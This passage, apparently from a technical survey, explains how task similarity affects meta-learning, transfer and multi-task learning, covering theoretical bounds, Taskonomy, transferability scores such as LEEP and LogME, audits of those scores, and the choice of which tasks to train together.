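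When tasks are drawn at random from an environment, the regret bound also gives a bound on risk. If the learner averages the vectors it used during the m steps, its excess risk on a new task is at most of order V/√m, plus terms that shrink as T grows. Here V is the scatter of the vectors that best fit each task's m examples, so it includes sampling noise and is positive even when the tasks are identical. For example, the average of four values with variance 1 typically misses the true mean by 0.5.

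A fixed centre is also a poor summary of tasks that drift. If the solution moves steadily from 0 to 10 over a thousand tasks, V is about 2.9, although each solution is only 0.01 from the one before. Khodak and colleagues therefore proved a version of the bound in which the start follows a moving reference point. This bound grows with the total distance the reference moves and with how far the solutions lie from it.

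### Opposite solutions on one line

Suppose that half of the tasks have their solution at +10 and half at −10, along the same line in a 100-dimensional space. The centre is at 0 and V is 10. If D is also 10, the learned start gives no advantage. But the solutions share a one-dimensional subspace, so in linear regression a learner restricted to that line has an excess risk of about 1/m on a new task instead of 100/m.

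The two kinds of similarity can disagree in the other direction as well. Let the centre have length 10, and let each of the 100 coordinates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then V is 1, which is small compared with 10, but no subspace smaller than the whole space contains all the solutions. (The line through the centre comes close, which is why methods that tolerate slightly different subspaces could still use it.)

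A learner can exploit the line by using a separate step size for each coordinate, but not by learning a start alone. In the first example, suppose the line is the first coordinate axis and the gradients are equally large in all 100 coordinates. Applying the five-step argument to each coordinate replaces GV√m with the sum of G_jV_j√m over all coordinates, where G_j and V_j are the gradient size and the spread in coordinate j. Only the first coordinate has any spread, and G_1 is G/10, so the bound falls from 10·G√m to G√m. The learner takes large steps along the line and hardly moves in the other 99 directions.

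Khodak and colleagues showed how to learn these step sizes from how far the parameters moved along each coordinate in earlier tasks. The extra loss shrinks like T^(−2/5). If the line does not follow an axis, the learner needs a full matrix of step sizes, and the extra loss shrinks only like T^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 would then take 100 million tasks.

The method gave the later layers of an image network larger steps than the early ones, which fits the usual practice of sharing features and relearning the head. Its effect on accuracy was small and not always positive. With one training image per class, it raised Reptile's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 50.0 to 50.7 per cent. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 89.4 to 86.7 per cent, and the method matched ordinary Reptile only when it kept adjusting the step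 sizes during the new task.

### Pulling each task towards a centre

Starting at φ is closely related to penalising distance from φ. If the losses are linear in the parameters, gradient descent from φ with step size η visits the same points as a learner that at each step picks the θ that minimises |θ − φ|²/(2η) plus the losses so far, so a smaller step size means a stronger penalty.

The penalty is older than MAML. Evgeniou, Micchelli and Pontil (2005), in *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods*, built on a 2004 proposal by Evgeniou and Pontil to fit all tasks at once while penalising each solution's squared distance from their average. A strong penalty gives one model for everyone, and a weak one gives separate models. They tested it on the product choices of up to 200 customers, treating each customer as a task. These are the error rates in per cent:

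| Examples per customer | One model for all 200 | Separate models | Joint fit, 50 customers | Joint fit, 200 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.1 | 29.9 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| 90 | 38.8 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 |

The comparison slightly favours the separate models, because the researchers tuned those on the test data. The joint fit helped most when there were many customers and few examples. With fewer than about 20 customers, it did worse than separate models at the same penalty strength, presumably because the estimated average was too noisy to be worth moving towards. With ten customers, a weaker penalty still helped.

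They also tried a distance measure that let solutions move more freely in the directions in which customers varied most, which is the same idea as using a separate step size for each direction. With 200 customers, this cut the error to 17.5 per cent at 90 examples each. At 20 examples each, the error was 28.5 per cent, worse than with the plain penalty, because the directions of variation are harder to estimate than the centre.

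Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization*, proved a guarantee for new tasks. Their learner runs gradient descent with a penalty on the squared distance from a centre h. Up to constants and a logarithm, the average excess risk on a task with n examples is at most

(typical distance of the solutions from h) / √n.

With h = 0, the distance in the numerator is the typical length of the solutions. With h at their mean, it is V. The learner can estimate the mean from T earlier tasks, which adds a term of order 1/√T to the bound. In one simulation, each of 30 weights had mean 4 and standard deviation 1 across tasks, so setting h to the mean should cut the bound to about a quarter of its value at h = 0. With ten examples per task, the learned h did much better than h = 0. Learning h also helped on survey data in which 180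 people each rated 20 computers.

Denevi and colleagues say that their method is not prone to negative transfer, because in the worst case their bound matches the one for learning each task separately. But the bound applies to the average over tasks, so it does not rule out negative transfer for a task whose solution is at 10 when most of the others are at 0. The bound also assumes a penalty suited to V, which the learner does not know. In the experiments, they chose the penalty by validation.

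### One source with nearby coefficients

With a single source, the natural centre is the source's own solution. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* gives an exact condition for when shrinking towards it beats shrinking towards zero. Let w_s and w_t be the true coefficient vectors of the two tasks, let p be the number of coefficients and let σ² be the source noise. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and there are fewer examples than coefficients in both tasks. If the source model fits its data exactly, without any penalty of its own, transfer helps if and only if

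|w_t|² > |w_t − w_s|² + σ² · p/(p − n_s − 1).

So the source solution must be closer to the target solution than zero is, by enough to offset the source's noise. With p = 500, n_s = 250 and σ² = 1, the required margin in squared distance is about 2. Two coefficient vectors of length 2 must then be within about 41 degrees of each other. If both have length 1, transfer fails even when the tasks are identical.

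More source data can make this worse. At n_s = 490 the margin rises to about 56, because a model that exactly fits nearly as many noisy examples as it has coefficients is very unstable. The remedy is to regularise the source model, and the paper shows that the best penalty for transfer is usually not the best one for the source task. The useful part of the source solution is the projection of w_t onto it. When that projection is shorter than w_s, the source model should be shrunk more than is best for the source task. In simulation, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best one for the source task when the projection was 0.8 times as long as w_s, and about 0.7 times when it was 1.2 times as long.

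Small neural networks trained on digits, photographs and newsgroup posts also transferred best with stronger regularisation than was best for the source task. For the digits and photographs, the best value was the strongest one tested, so the optimum may be stronger still. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) suggests a similar pattern with other losses. In that setting, transfer may lose its advantage if the two tasks' coefficients are far apart or the source estimate has a large error.

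In genetics, a regression may have thousands of coefficients, most of them zero. Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, measured the gap between source and target by h, the sum of the absolute differences between their coefficients. When many coefficients differ, h is a stricter measure than Euclidean distance. Changing one coefficient by 1 and changing 100 coefficients by 0.1 each both give a Euclidean distance of 1, but h is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

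Their method has two steps. It first pools the target data with the useful sources and fits the Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. It then uses the target data alone to estimate a correction, with the same kind of penalty. If s target coefficients are nonzero, the squared error is, up to constants,

s·log p/(n_s + n_t) + min{s·log p/n_t, h·√(log p/n_t), h²}.

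The first term is the cost of the pooled fit. The second is the cost of the gap, which the learner can ignore (h²), correct, or avoid by in effect starting again from target data. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants. With p = 1,000, s = 5, 200 target examples and 5,000 source examples, the formula gives:

| Gap h | Error with the sources | Error with target data alone |
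|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

### Limiting the pull

The table assumes that the useful sources are already known, but the full method, Trans-Lasso, does not need this. It builds several candidate estimates from different sets of sources and uses the data to combine them. The combination is never much worse than the best candidate, and Li and colleagues guarantee that it is not much worse than the Lasso on target data alone, however misleading the sources are. On gene-expression data, Trans-Lasso improved predictions for one tissue by using data from others.

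Another safeguard is to penalise the distance from the centre rather than its square, an idea Duan and Wang developed for multitask learning. A squared penalty pulls harder the further away the centre is, so a bad centre can add unlimited error, whereas a penalty on the distance itself pulls equally hard at any range. Suppose we are estimating a single number, and the target data alone give an estimate with standard error 1. The penalty moves that estimate towards the centre by at most 1, stopping if it gets there. If the centre is exactly right, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.15. However wrong the centre is, the error rises to no more than 2. The learner does not have to decide whether the tasks are similar, but its error can still rise when they are not, which is unavoidable for a single mean.

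Choosing the limit requires knowing roughly how noisy the target estimate is, which can be hard to find out. *Why Transfer Learning Fails Under Target Non-Identifiability* (Kobayashi, 2026) studies linear regression in which the target data cannot determine all the coefficients. The exact condition for negative transfer then depends on the true target coefficients, which are unknown. Kobayashi replaces it with a condition that can be checked from data, but this requires assuming an upper bound on the gap between source and target.

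### Comparing the tasks' data instead of their parameters

PAC-Bayesian bounds lead back to parameter distance by another route. They apply to a learner that draws its parameters at random from a distribution, the posterior, which it chooses after seeing the data. Before seeing the data, it must fix another distribution, the prior. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version of the bound holds with probability 1 − δ:

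average risk ≤ average training loss + √((KL + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. If both are normal distributions with standard deviation s in every direction, centred at θ and φ, then KL = |θ − φ|²/(2s²). Learning a prior from earlier tasks is then much the same as learning a starting point. With 100 examples, s = 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is 0.20 if the solution is 1 away from the prior's centre. At a distance of 10 it is 1.01, and the bound is useless.

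Jose and Simeone (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning*, put similarity into the bound directly. They draw two tasks at random from the environment, compare the distributions of their m-example datasets, and call the average KL divergence ε. If each task is to estimate a mean, the noise has variance σ² and the means have variance V² across tasks, then

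ε = m·V²/σ².

The bound is on the difference between the loss on a new task and the training loss on the observed tasks. The proof splits this difference into the new task's own generalisation error and the difference in training loss between the new task and the observed ones. The KL divergence limits the second part, because it limits how much an average loss can change from one distribution to another. If the loss cannot exceed L, the second part adds at least L·√(ε/2) to the bound, however many tasks the learner has seen.

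This bound is loose. The difference between two losses can never exceed L, so the bound is useless once ε reaches 2. If the means vary half as much as the noise, ε reaches 2 at eight examples per task, and more data per task makes the bound larger. Reducing the noise also makes it larger. Cutting the noise variance to a hundredth multiplies ε by 100, although the solutions are no further apart and each task is easier.

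Jose and Simeone also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The similarity term is therefore at most 1.18·L, so this version of the bound is always finite but can still exceed the largest possible loss.

The second example is ridge regression with two coefficients, in which the learner shrinks each task's solution towards a centre learned from four tasks of six examples each. As the true coefficients spread out, the average size of the gap between new-task loss and training loss grew, and so did both bounds. The bounds therefore track this gap better than an older measure, which lets positive and negative gaps cancel before taking the absolute value and hardly changed. But the noise variance was 1.1, so the KL term alone exceeds the largest possible loss once the coefficients' variance is above about 0.37. A large ε also doesn't mean that transfer hurts,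 because the bound doesn't compare the learner with one that ignores the other tasks.

An earlier paper, *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020), covers new tasks that come from a different environment than the training tasks, as when a health app trained on one population is used by another. Its bound on the average gap has an extra term, the KL divergence between the data distributions of the two environments. The paper also turns a PAC-Bayesian bound into a training objective. In an experiment, this objective could do better than minimising the training loss when there were few tasks and examples.

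Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning*, point out that earlier information-theoretic bounds did not establish how fast their information terms shrink as the amount of data grows. They pair each possible training example with a spare one and flip a coin to choose which of the two the learner sees. Their bound depends on how much the resulting losses reveal about the coin flips. For tasks with a shared representation, the bound shrinks at the same rate as the classical bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues. That rate has no term for how far apart the tasks are.

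## Vision tasks: measuring transfer directly and predicting it cheaply

With the measures described so far, researchers start from a definition of similarity and derive what it implies for the error. They can instead run the transfer and measure the result. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) did this in *Taskonomy* for 26 computer vision tasks, such as finding edges, estimating the distance to each point in an image, and classifying the scene.

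Thrun and O'Sullivan's *Discovering Structure in Multiple Learning Tasks* (1996) was the forerunner. They learned a distance metric for nearest-neighbour classification on each task, tested it on the other tasks, and grouped tasks whose metrics worked well for one another. For a new task, they used the metric of the group that suited it best.

### Three thousand transfers

Zamir and colleagues built a dataset of 4 million indoor images from about 600 buildings, with a label for every task on every image. Differences in transfer therefore could not come from differences in the images. They used part of this dataset in four steps:

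1. Train one network per task on 120,000 images. Each network has a large encoder, which computes features from the image, and a smaller decoder, which turns the features into an answer.
2. Freeze the encoder of each source task. For each target task, train a small readout network to produce the answer from those features, using at most 16,000 images.
3. For each target, compare the sources in pairs by counting the test images on which each does better, and turn the counts into scores.
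4. Given a limit on how many tasks to train in full, choose those tasks and the sources that each remaining task should use.

The readout is deliberately small because a large one trained on plenty of data could solve the target task from almost any features, or from the raw image. Its performance would then not show which sources had already extracted the information the target needs.

The third step is necessary because the tasks have losses in different units. If source A beats source B on 75 per cent of test images, A counts as three times as good. With two sources, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and with more, they are the leading eigenvector of the matrix of these ratios. The scores for each target always add up to 1, so they rank the sources but don't show whether even the best one beats training from scratch, which Zamir and colleagues tested separately.

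The last step is an integer program that maximises the total score within the budget. A target may use several sources at once. For example, giving the readout features for both 3D edges and curvature made individual stairs visible in its output.

For a set of ten tasks, this approach needed about two thirds fewer labels than separate training, with nearly the same performance. A rough calculation shows that the saving comes from training only a few networks in full. Training ten networks separately on 120,000 images each takes 1.2 million labels. Training three in full and the other seven with 16,000 labels each takes 472,000, or 61 per cent fewer. With two trained in full, the saving is 69 per cent. The choice of sources also mattered, since randomly chosen transfers did much worse.

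The tasks fell into groups that match intuition: 2D tasks, 3D tasks, tasks about the geometry of the whole scene, and tasks about meaning. Transfer worked better from surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face) to depth than from depth to normals, even though normals can be calculated from changes in depth. Transferring through an intermediate task almost never did better than transferring directly.

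These results hardly changed when Zamir and colleagues varied the size of the networks fourfold and the amount of transfer data sixteenfold. The ranking of source tasks also held fairly well on two other image collections, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.86. But the results apply to frozen features from the convolutional networks of 2018, and the researchers say the results are in principle specific to the model and data. They also concern training on one task after another, and the pairs of tasks that do best this way are not necessarily those that do best when trained together.

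The main obstacle to measuring transfer directly is the compute it takes. The roughly 3,000 transfers took 47,886 GPU hours, or about five and a half years on a single GPU, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks. At the same rate, measuring every pair among 1,460 tasks would take about 34 million GPU hours. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) compares the features of the trained networks instead of running the transfers, but this still requires a trained network for every task.

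### Predicting through the source labels

Many scores that require less computation address the narrower problem of choosing among existing pre-trained models for a given target. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) proposed one called *LEEP* (log expected empirical prediction), which only requires running the source model once over the labelled target data.

Suppose the source model distinguishes cats from trucks, and the target task is to distinguish dogs from cars. There are four labelled target images:

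| Target image | Source model's probability of "cat" | Source model's probability of "truck" | Resulting probability of the correct target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Second dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| First car | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Second car | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The probabilities of "cat" add up to 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from the dogs. The estimated probability of "dog" given "cat" is therefore 1.6/2.0 = 0.8, and by the same calculation it is 0.2 given "truck". For the first dog, predicting the target label through the source labels gives 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74. LEEP is the average logarithm of the last column:

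LEEP = (1/n) · Σ_i log( Σ_z P(y_i | z) · θ_z(x_i) ),

where θ_z(x_i) is the source model's probability of source label z for input x_i, and P(y | z) is the estimated probability of target label y given z. Here LEEP is −0.39. It would be −0.69 if the source model gave every image equal probabilities, and 0 if it separated dogs from cars perfectly. The meaning of the source labels is irrelevant. A model that confidently calls every dog a truck and every car a cat also gets 0.

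Nguyen and colleagues drew 200 target tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The correlation between LEEP and accuracy after transfer was above 0.94. But the tasks had from 2 to 100 classes, and extra classes tend to lower both accuracy and LEEP whatever the source, so much of the correlation may reflect the number of classes. When every task had five classes with 50 images each, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.80, although the smaller samples probably account for some of the drop.

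These correlations are also across different targets for a fixed source, whereas a practitioner usually has one target and several possible sources. In a test with nine source models, LEEP predicted accuracy well when only the head was retrained, but neither LEEP nor the scores compared with it did so when the whole network was fine-tuned.

### Scoring the features

Not every pre-trained model has source labels. Many learn from unlabelled images or text, and You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, therefore used only the features. They model the target label as a weighted sum of the features plus noise. With 512 features and 250 images, some set of weights will usually fit any labels perfectly, so the quality of the best fit is uninformative. LogME uses the evidence instead, which averages the fit over all possible weights w:

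p(y | F) = ∫ p(y | F, w) · p(w) dw,

where F contains the features of the target inputs and p(w) is a normal distribution centred at zero. The evidence is high when a large share of plausible weights fit the labels reasonably well. LogME is its logarithm divided by the number of examples, with the noise level and the spread of the weights set to the values that make it largest. You and colleagues found it up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning.

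The H-score, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how well the features separate the target classes:

H = trace(C⁻¹ · B),

where C is the covariance matrix of the features and B is the covariance matrix of the class averages. With a single feature, H is the share of its variance that lies between classes. If two equally common classes have averages of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1 within each class, then B = 1, C = 2 and H = 0.5.

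Computing the H-score requires inverting C, which goes wrong when there are more features than examples. In 11 of the 23 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the H-score had no significant correlation with performance. All 11 used a network with 512 features and at most 360 target images. On equally small datasets, a network with 64 features gave correlations between 0.74 and 0.90. *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) described this failure and improved the score by regularising the covariance estimates.

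### Comparing tasks and datasets

The next two methods compare one task or dataset with another, without needing the model that will be transferred. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, described each task by which parts of a network it relies on. They took one "probe" network, trained a new head on it for each task, and calculated the Fisher information of each weight w_j in the feature extractor:

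F_j = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w_j)².

F_j is large if a small change in weight j would change the predictions a lot. Averaging F_j within each filter of the network gives a list of numbers that is the task's fingerprint. Inputs near the decision boundary contribute most to F_j. In a yes-or-no task, an input with predicted probability p contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), so an input predicted at 0.5 contributes about 25 times as much as one predicted at 0.99.

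The basic distance between two fingerprints is the same in both directions. Achille and colleagues also tried a directional version, which favours complex source tasks:

d(a → b) = d(a, b) − 0.15 · d(a, trivial task).

They used both to choose among specialised feature extractors for new tasks. The table shows how much higher the error was than with the best available extractor:

| Method of choosing | Species recognition | Mixed tasks |
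|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 112% |
| Always a general network trained on ImageNet | 30% | 76% |
| Symmetric distance | 43% | 40% |
| Directional distance | 10% | 29% |

On species recognition, the symmetric distance did worse than always using the general network, because the most similar tasks were sometimes too simple to produce good features. The result also depended on the probe, and using an older kind of network as the probe raised the 10 per cent to 38 per cent.

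*Fishers for Free?* (2025) reduces the computation by approximating the Fisher information with squared gradients that training already accumulates. In a test on transfer between language tasks, the approximation ranked source datasets better than the usual calculation, and both ranked them better than the simple rule of preferring larger datasets.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, proposed a distance that requires no training. It represents each label by the distribution of the inputs that carry it, so it can compare datasets with no labels in common. The distance between two labelled examples is

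√(|x − x′|² + W(y, y′)²),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the inputs labelled y and those labelled y′. The distance between the datasets is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one dataset into the other.

Suppose both datasets contain the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. One dataset groups them by label as {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and the other as {0, 3} and {1, 2}. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is 0 because the inputs are identical, but this distance is about 1.2. If the groups are the same and only the label names are swapped, this distance is also 0. A distance of 0 is reasonable if the learner will train a new head, but a source classifier used unchanged would get every target input wrong.

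In an experiment with handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, the distance correlated strongly with the benefit of transfer. Handwritten letters were closer to the MNIST digits than a second set of digits was, and they were also the best source for transfer to MNIST. The distance is symmetric, so it cannot show when transfer works better in one direction than the other, as it does between normals and depth. By design, it also leaves out the loss and the class of predictors. The exact version is slow, since doubling the size of both datasets can multiply the running time by more than 32. Approximating each label's inputs by a normal distribution reduces this factor to about 4, and *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a faster alternative.

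The five scores have different requirements:

| Score | What it needs | Training | Depends on direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEEP | A source classifier and labelled target data | None | Yes |
| LogME | A source feature extractor and labelled target data | None beyond a quick linear calculation | Yes |
| H-score | A source feature extractor and labelled target data | None | Yes |
| Task2Vec | A probe network and labelled data from both tasks | A new head for each task | Only with the correction for complexity |
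| Optimal transport dataset distance | Labelled data from both tasks | None | No |

### How well the scores predict transfer

Researchers usually judge these scores by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one averages 0. The weighted version gives more weight to the best models.

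A high τ may only mean that the comparison was easy. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, studied the standard benchmark, which has 11 image networks, mostly larger and smaller versions of two designs. The largest network of one design came first on eight of the ten datasets they examined. They ranked the networks once, mainly by size, and used that ranking for every target. Over six datasets, its average weighted τ was 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME and 0.55 for the H-score. They already knew which networks tended to do best when they chose this ranking, but anyone choosing a model could know that too.

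When Singh and colleagues removed the four largest networks, every score they tested fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. The size of a score difference was also hard to interpret. On photographs of pets, a difference of 0.09 in LogME could correspond to an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

How well a score predicts transfer also depends on the source data. In *Benchmarking Transferability*, Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) tested ETran, a score that partly measures whether the target images resemble the model's training data. Its average correlation with actual performance was 0.56 for networks trained on ImageNet, but only 0.14 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. They also proposed a score that needs no target labels. The model labels the target images itself and trains on those labels for two epochs, and the score measures how far its weights move. Less movement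 predicts better transfer. This score did better than the others for networks trained on CIFAR-100, but not for those trained on ImageNet.

An earlier audit by Agostinelli and colleagues, *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022), covered 715,000 variations of the experimental set-up and found that small changes could alter which score performed best. The choice of target dataset had the largest effect. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, kept the target dataset fixed and varied only the sample drawn from it. On five random samples of about 27 breast ultrasound images, LogME ranked a network trained on blood cells first four times and last once, while LEEP ranked it last every time.

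Even with all the target data, seven scores agreed poorly with the actual ranking of the networks after fine-tuning on eight medical datasets. The actual ranking also depended on how performance was measured. With breast ultrasound as the target, a network trained on colon tissue ranked second of twelve by accuracy but eleventh by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

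Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the test data. The ultrasound test set has 156 images, so an accuracy of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The twelve networks had accuracies between 78 and 89 per cent, and several were tied or nearly tied. On the blood-cell images, all the AUROC values were above 0.99. No score can reliably predict a ranking that might change with another test set, and in such cases the choice of source hardly matters.

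These audits mostly tested older convolutional image networks, so they leave open how well the scores would rank current models. But they show that a published correlation poorly predicts how well a score will work on a new target, especially a small one.

### When the best source is still harmful

Ranking the sources always puts one first, even if all of them would harm performance on the target. Claßen and colleagues point out that the scores they tested don't indicate whether transfer will be negative. On three of their datasets, networks trained only on the target did slightly better than every fine-tuned network, although the training set-ups differed.

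Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying Dataset Similarity to Guide Transfer Learning*, proposed a score meant to detect this. The Cross-Learning Score (CLS) tests each task's best predictor on the other task:

CLS = ½ · (source error of the target's best predictor + target error of the source's best predictor).

In practice, the learner trains a predictor on each dataset. If the inputs are normally distributed, the boundaries are linear and the labels have little noise, the score is approximately the angle between the two boundaries divided by 180 degrees. Boundaries 18 degrees apart give a score of 0.1, and perpendicular ones give 0.5.

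The learner then compares the score with e₀, the error of a model trained on the target alone, and SE, the standard error of e₀:

- **Positive zone:** the score is below e₀ + SE, so transfer should help.
- **Ambiguous zone:** the score is between e₀ + SE and e₀ + 5·SE.
- **Negative zone:** the score is above e₀ + 5·SE, so transfer is likely to do harm.

With e₀ = 0.20 and SE = 0.02, the ambiguous zone runs from 0.22 to 0.30. Sun and Zhang chose the multiples 1 and 5 because they worked well in experiments.

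The score averages the errors in both directions, so it can rule out a useful source. Suppose the two tasks share a best classifier, the target labels are clean, and 40 per cent of the source labels are wrong at random. With enough source data, the source-trained classifier makes no errors on the target. But even the best classifier disagrees with 40 per cent of the source labels, so the score is 0.2. If e₀ is 0.05 and SE is 0.01, the source falls well inside the negative zone. Sun and Zhang also allow a weighted average, and putting nearly all the weight on the target error would avoid this mistake.

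The score can also underestimate how well neural networks transfer, because their features may transfer well even if their predictions do not. Sun and Zhang note that it can lead to wrongly rejecting one set of digits as a source for another. They therefore describe a version that trains a shared encoder on both datasets and a separate head for each, then tests each head on the other dataset.

On patient survival data, all 11 source hospitals fell in the positive zone. Pooling the data lowered the error for ten of them and left it unchanged for the other. However, one of the specialised transfer methods raised the error for seven of the 11, so a source in the positive zone can still cause negative transfer with the wrong algorithm. Because no hospital fell in another zone, these results don't show whether the score can identify harmful sources.

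A second experiment, on telling dogs from wolves, did include such sources. Another set of dogs and wolves fell in the positive zone and reduced the error by 4.8 per cent. Cats versus dogs and horses versus camels fell in the negative zone and raised it by 7.9 and 9.1 per cent. All three predictions were correct, but the baseline error was only 1.65 per cent, so the largest change was 0.15 percentage points.

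### Correlations and bounds

The evidence that LogME, the H-score, Task2Vec and the optimal transport dataset distance predict transfer is mainly correlational. The zones of the Cross-Learning Score also come from experiments, although theory links the score itself to the angle between boundaries.

LEEP is the average log-likelihood of a particular predictor that uses the source model's output. If the retrained head can represent that predictor, the best head fits the target examples at least as well. This guarantee covers only the examples used to compute the score, and the error on new examples can be much higher.

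A related measure does lead to a bound on target risk. *Generalization Bounds for Deep Transfer Learning Using Majority Predictor Accuracy* (2022) considers a predictor that takes the source model's most likely label and replaces it with the target label that most often goes with it. A simple version of such a bound follows from counting. With K source labels and C target labels, there are C^K ways to match them. With probability 1 − δ, the target risk of the chosen predictor is therefore at most

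its error on the n target examples + √((K·ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With ten source labels, five target labels, 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is about 0.10. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, it is 0.90, and reducing it to 0.10 would take about 80,000 examples.

Other bounds use more of the features. Kazemi and colleagues describe PACTran, a score derived from PAC-Bayesian theory, which also produced some of the meta-learning bounds. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm's *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2024) bounds the target loss using the loss on a reference task and the differences between the two tasks' class frequencies, label sets and features. Such an upper bound can show that transfer will work well enough for some purpose, but the learner also needs to know the error without transfer to show that transfer beats learning from the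 target data alone.

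## Choosing which tasks to train together

*Taskonomy* transferred knowledge by training on one task after another. A self-driving car needs several outputs from each camera image within tens of milliseconds, so its engineers would rather train one network to compute them all at once. They must then decide which tasks should share a network. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley, Zamir and colleagues, 2019) studied this choice with five of the *Taskonomy* tasks: depth, surface normals, keypoints, edges, and semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to.

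### Thirty-one networks

Five tasks can form 31 groups, from single tasks to all five together. Standley and colleagues trained a network for each group on 3.9 million images, with a shared encoder and a small decoder for each task. They also trained five half-size networks on single tasks. They then used a search to find the set of networks that covered all five tasks with the lowest total loss, within a limit on total computation.

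In the first experiment, which used a small encoder, one network trained on all five tasks had a total loss 19 per cent higher than that of five separate networks of the same size, but the separate networks used five times as much computation. When each separate network was limited to a fifth of the computation, the two approaches were about equal. Good groupings of tasks did better than either. With the computation of two and a half networks, the best grouping beat five full-size separate networks. Even with no limit on computation, the best network for each of segmentation, depth and edges was one trained on three tasks and used only for that one.

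For each pair of tasks, Standley and colleagues also averaged the two changes in performance from training together, compared with separate half-size networks. These are some of the results beside the transfer scores from *Taskonomy*:

| Pair | Change from training together | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and normals | −0.5% | 1.9% |
| Segmentation and normals | −1.4% | 1.8% |
| Segmentation and depth | −0.6% | 1.7% |
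| Segmentation and edges | −15.8% | 0.7% |
| Depth and keypoints | +2.4% | 0.4% |
| Normals and edges | +4.0% | 0.1% |

The three pairs with the best transfer all did slightly worse when trained together, and the pair that trained best together had one of the lowest transfer scores. Over all ten pairs, the correlation between transfer and joint training performance was −0.12, and in three further experiments it was between −0.14 and −0.24. Transfer scores are therefore a poor guide to joint training, though ten pairs are too few to show that the two are unrelated, since a correlation of −0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.55.

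The averages also don't show when one task in a pair improves and the other gets worse. Training with normals improved the other task in 15 of the 16 pairs that included them, but performance on normals usually got worse.

The second experiment used an encoder with about four times as many parameters. The average change over the 20 ordered pairs rose from −1 to +14 per cent, mostly because of a few very large gains on edges and keypoints. Standley and colleagues concluded that tasks are much more likely to benefit in a larger network, but the number of improvements rose only from 11 to 12, and the median change stayed at about 1.4 per cent. Different pairs worked well in the two networks, and the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.08.

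With 5 per cent of the images, only 8 of the 20 changes were improvements, although people often expect sharing to help most when data are scarce. Similar tasks can still work well together. In the last experiment, which used a different set of tasks, four closely related 3D tasks nearly all helped one another.

### How a shared layer makes tasks compete

A transfer test freezes the source task's features and measures whether they contain the information the target task requires. In joint training, both tasks shape the features, which have to work for both. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed joint training with a linear shared layer.

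If k regression tasks share a layer with at least k outputs, the layer can use one output for each task's own solution. The best joint fit is then the same as k separate fits, so training the tasks together neither helps nor harms them.

With a narrower layer, the tasks have to share its outputs. Suppose two tasks have coefficient vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the layer has a single output. The layer can then learn only one direction, which each head rescales. If that direction is at an angle φ to the first vector, the excess risks are sin²φ and cos²φ. These add up to 1, so lowering one task's risk raises the other's by the same amount.

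Differences between the tasks' inputs can also make joint training harmful, even when the coefficients nearly agree. Suppose the target's coefficients are (1, 0) and the source's are (1, 0.2), 11 degrees apart. The noise has variance 1, the target has 50 examples, and the source has plenty. Joint training weights the two tasks' average losses equally. Training on the target alone gives an excess risk of about 2/50 = 0.04.

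If every input has variance 1, a single-output layer settles near the direction (1, 0.1), halfway between the two tasks' coefficients. The target's excess risk is then about 0.035, so joint training helps a little. If the source's second input instead has variance 100, errors in the second coefficient raise the source's loss much more, and the layer moves to about (1, 0.19). The target's excess risk rises to about 0.056, which is negative transfer, even though neither task's coefficients have changed.

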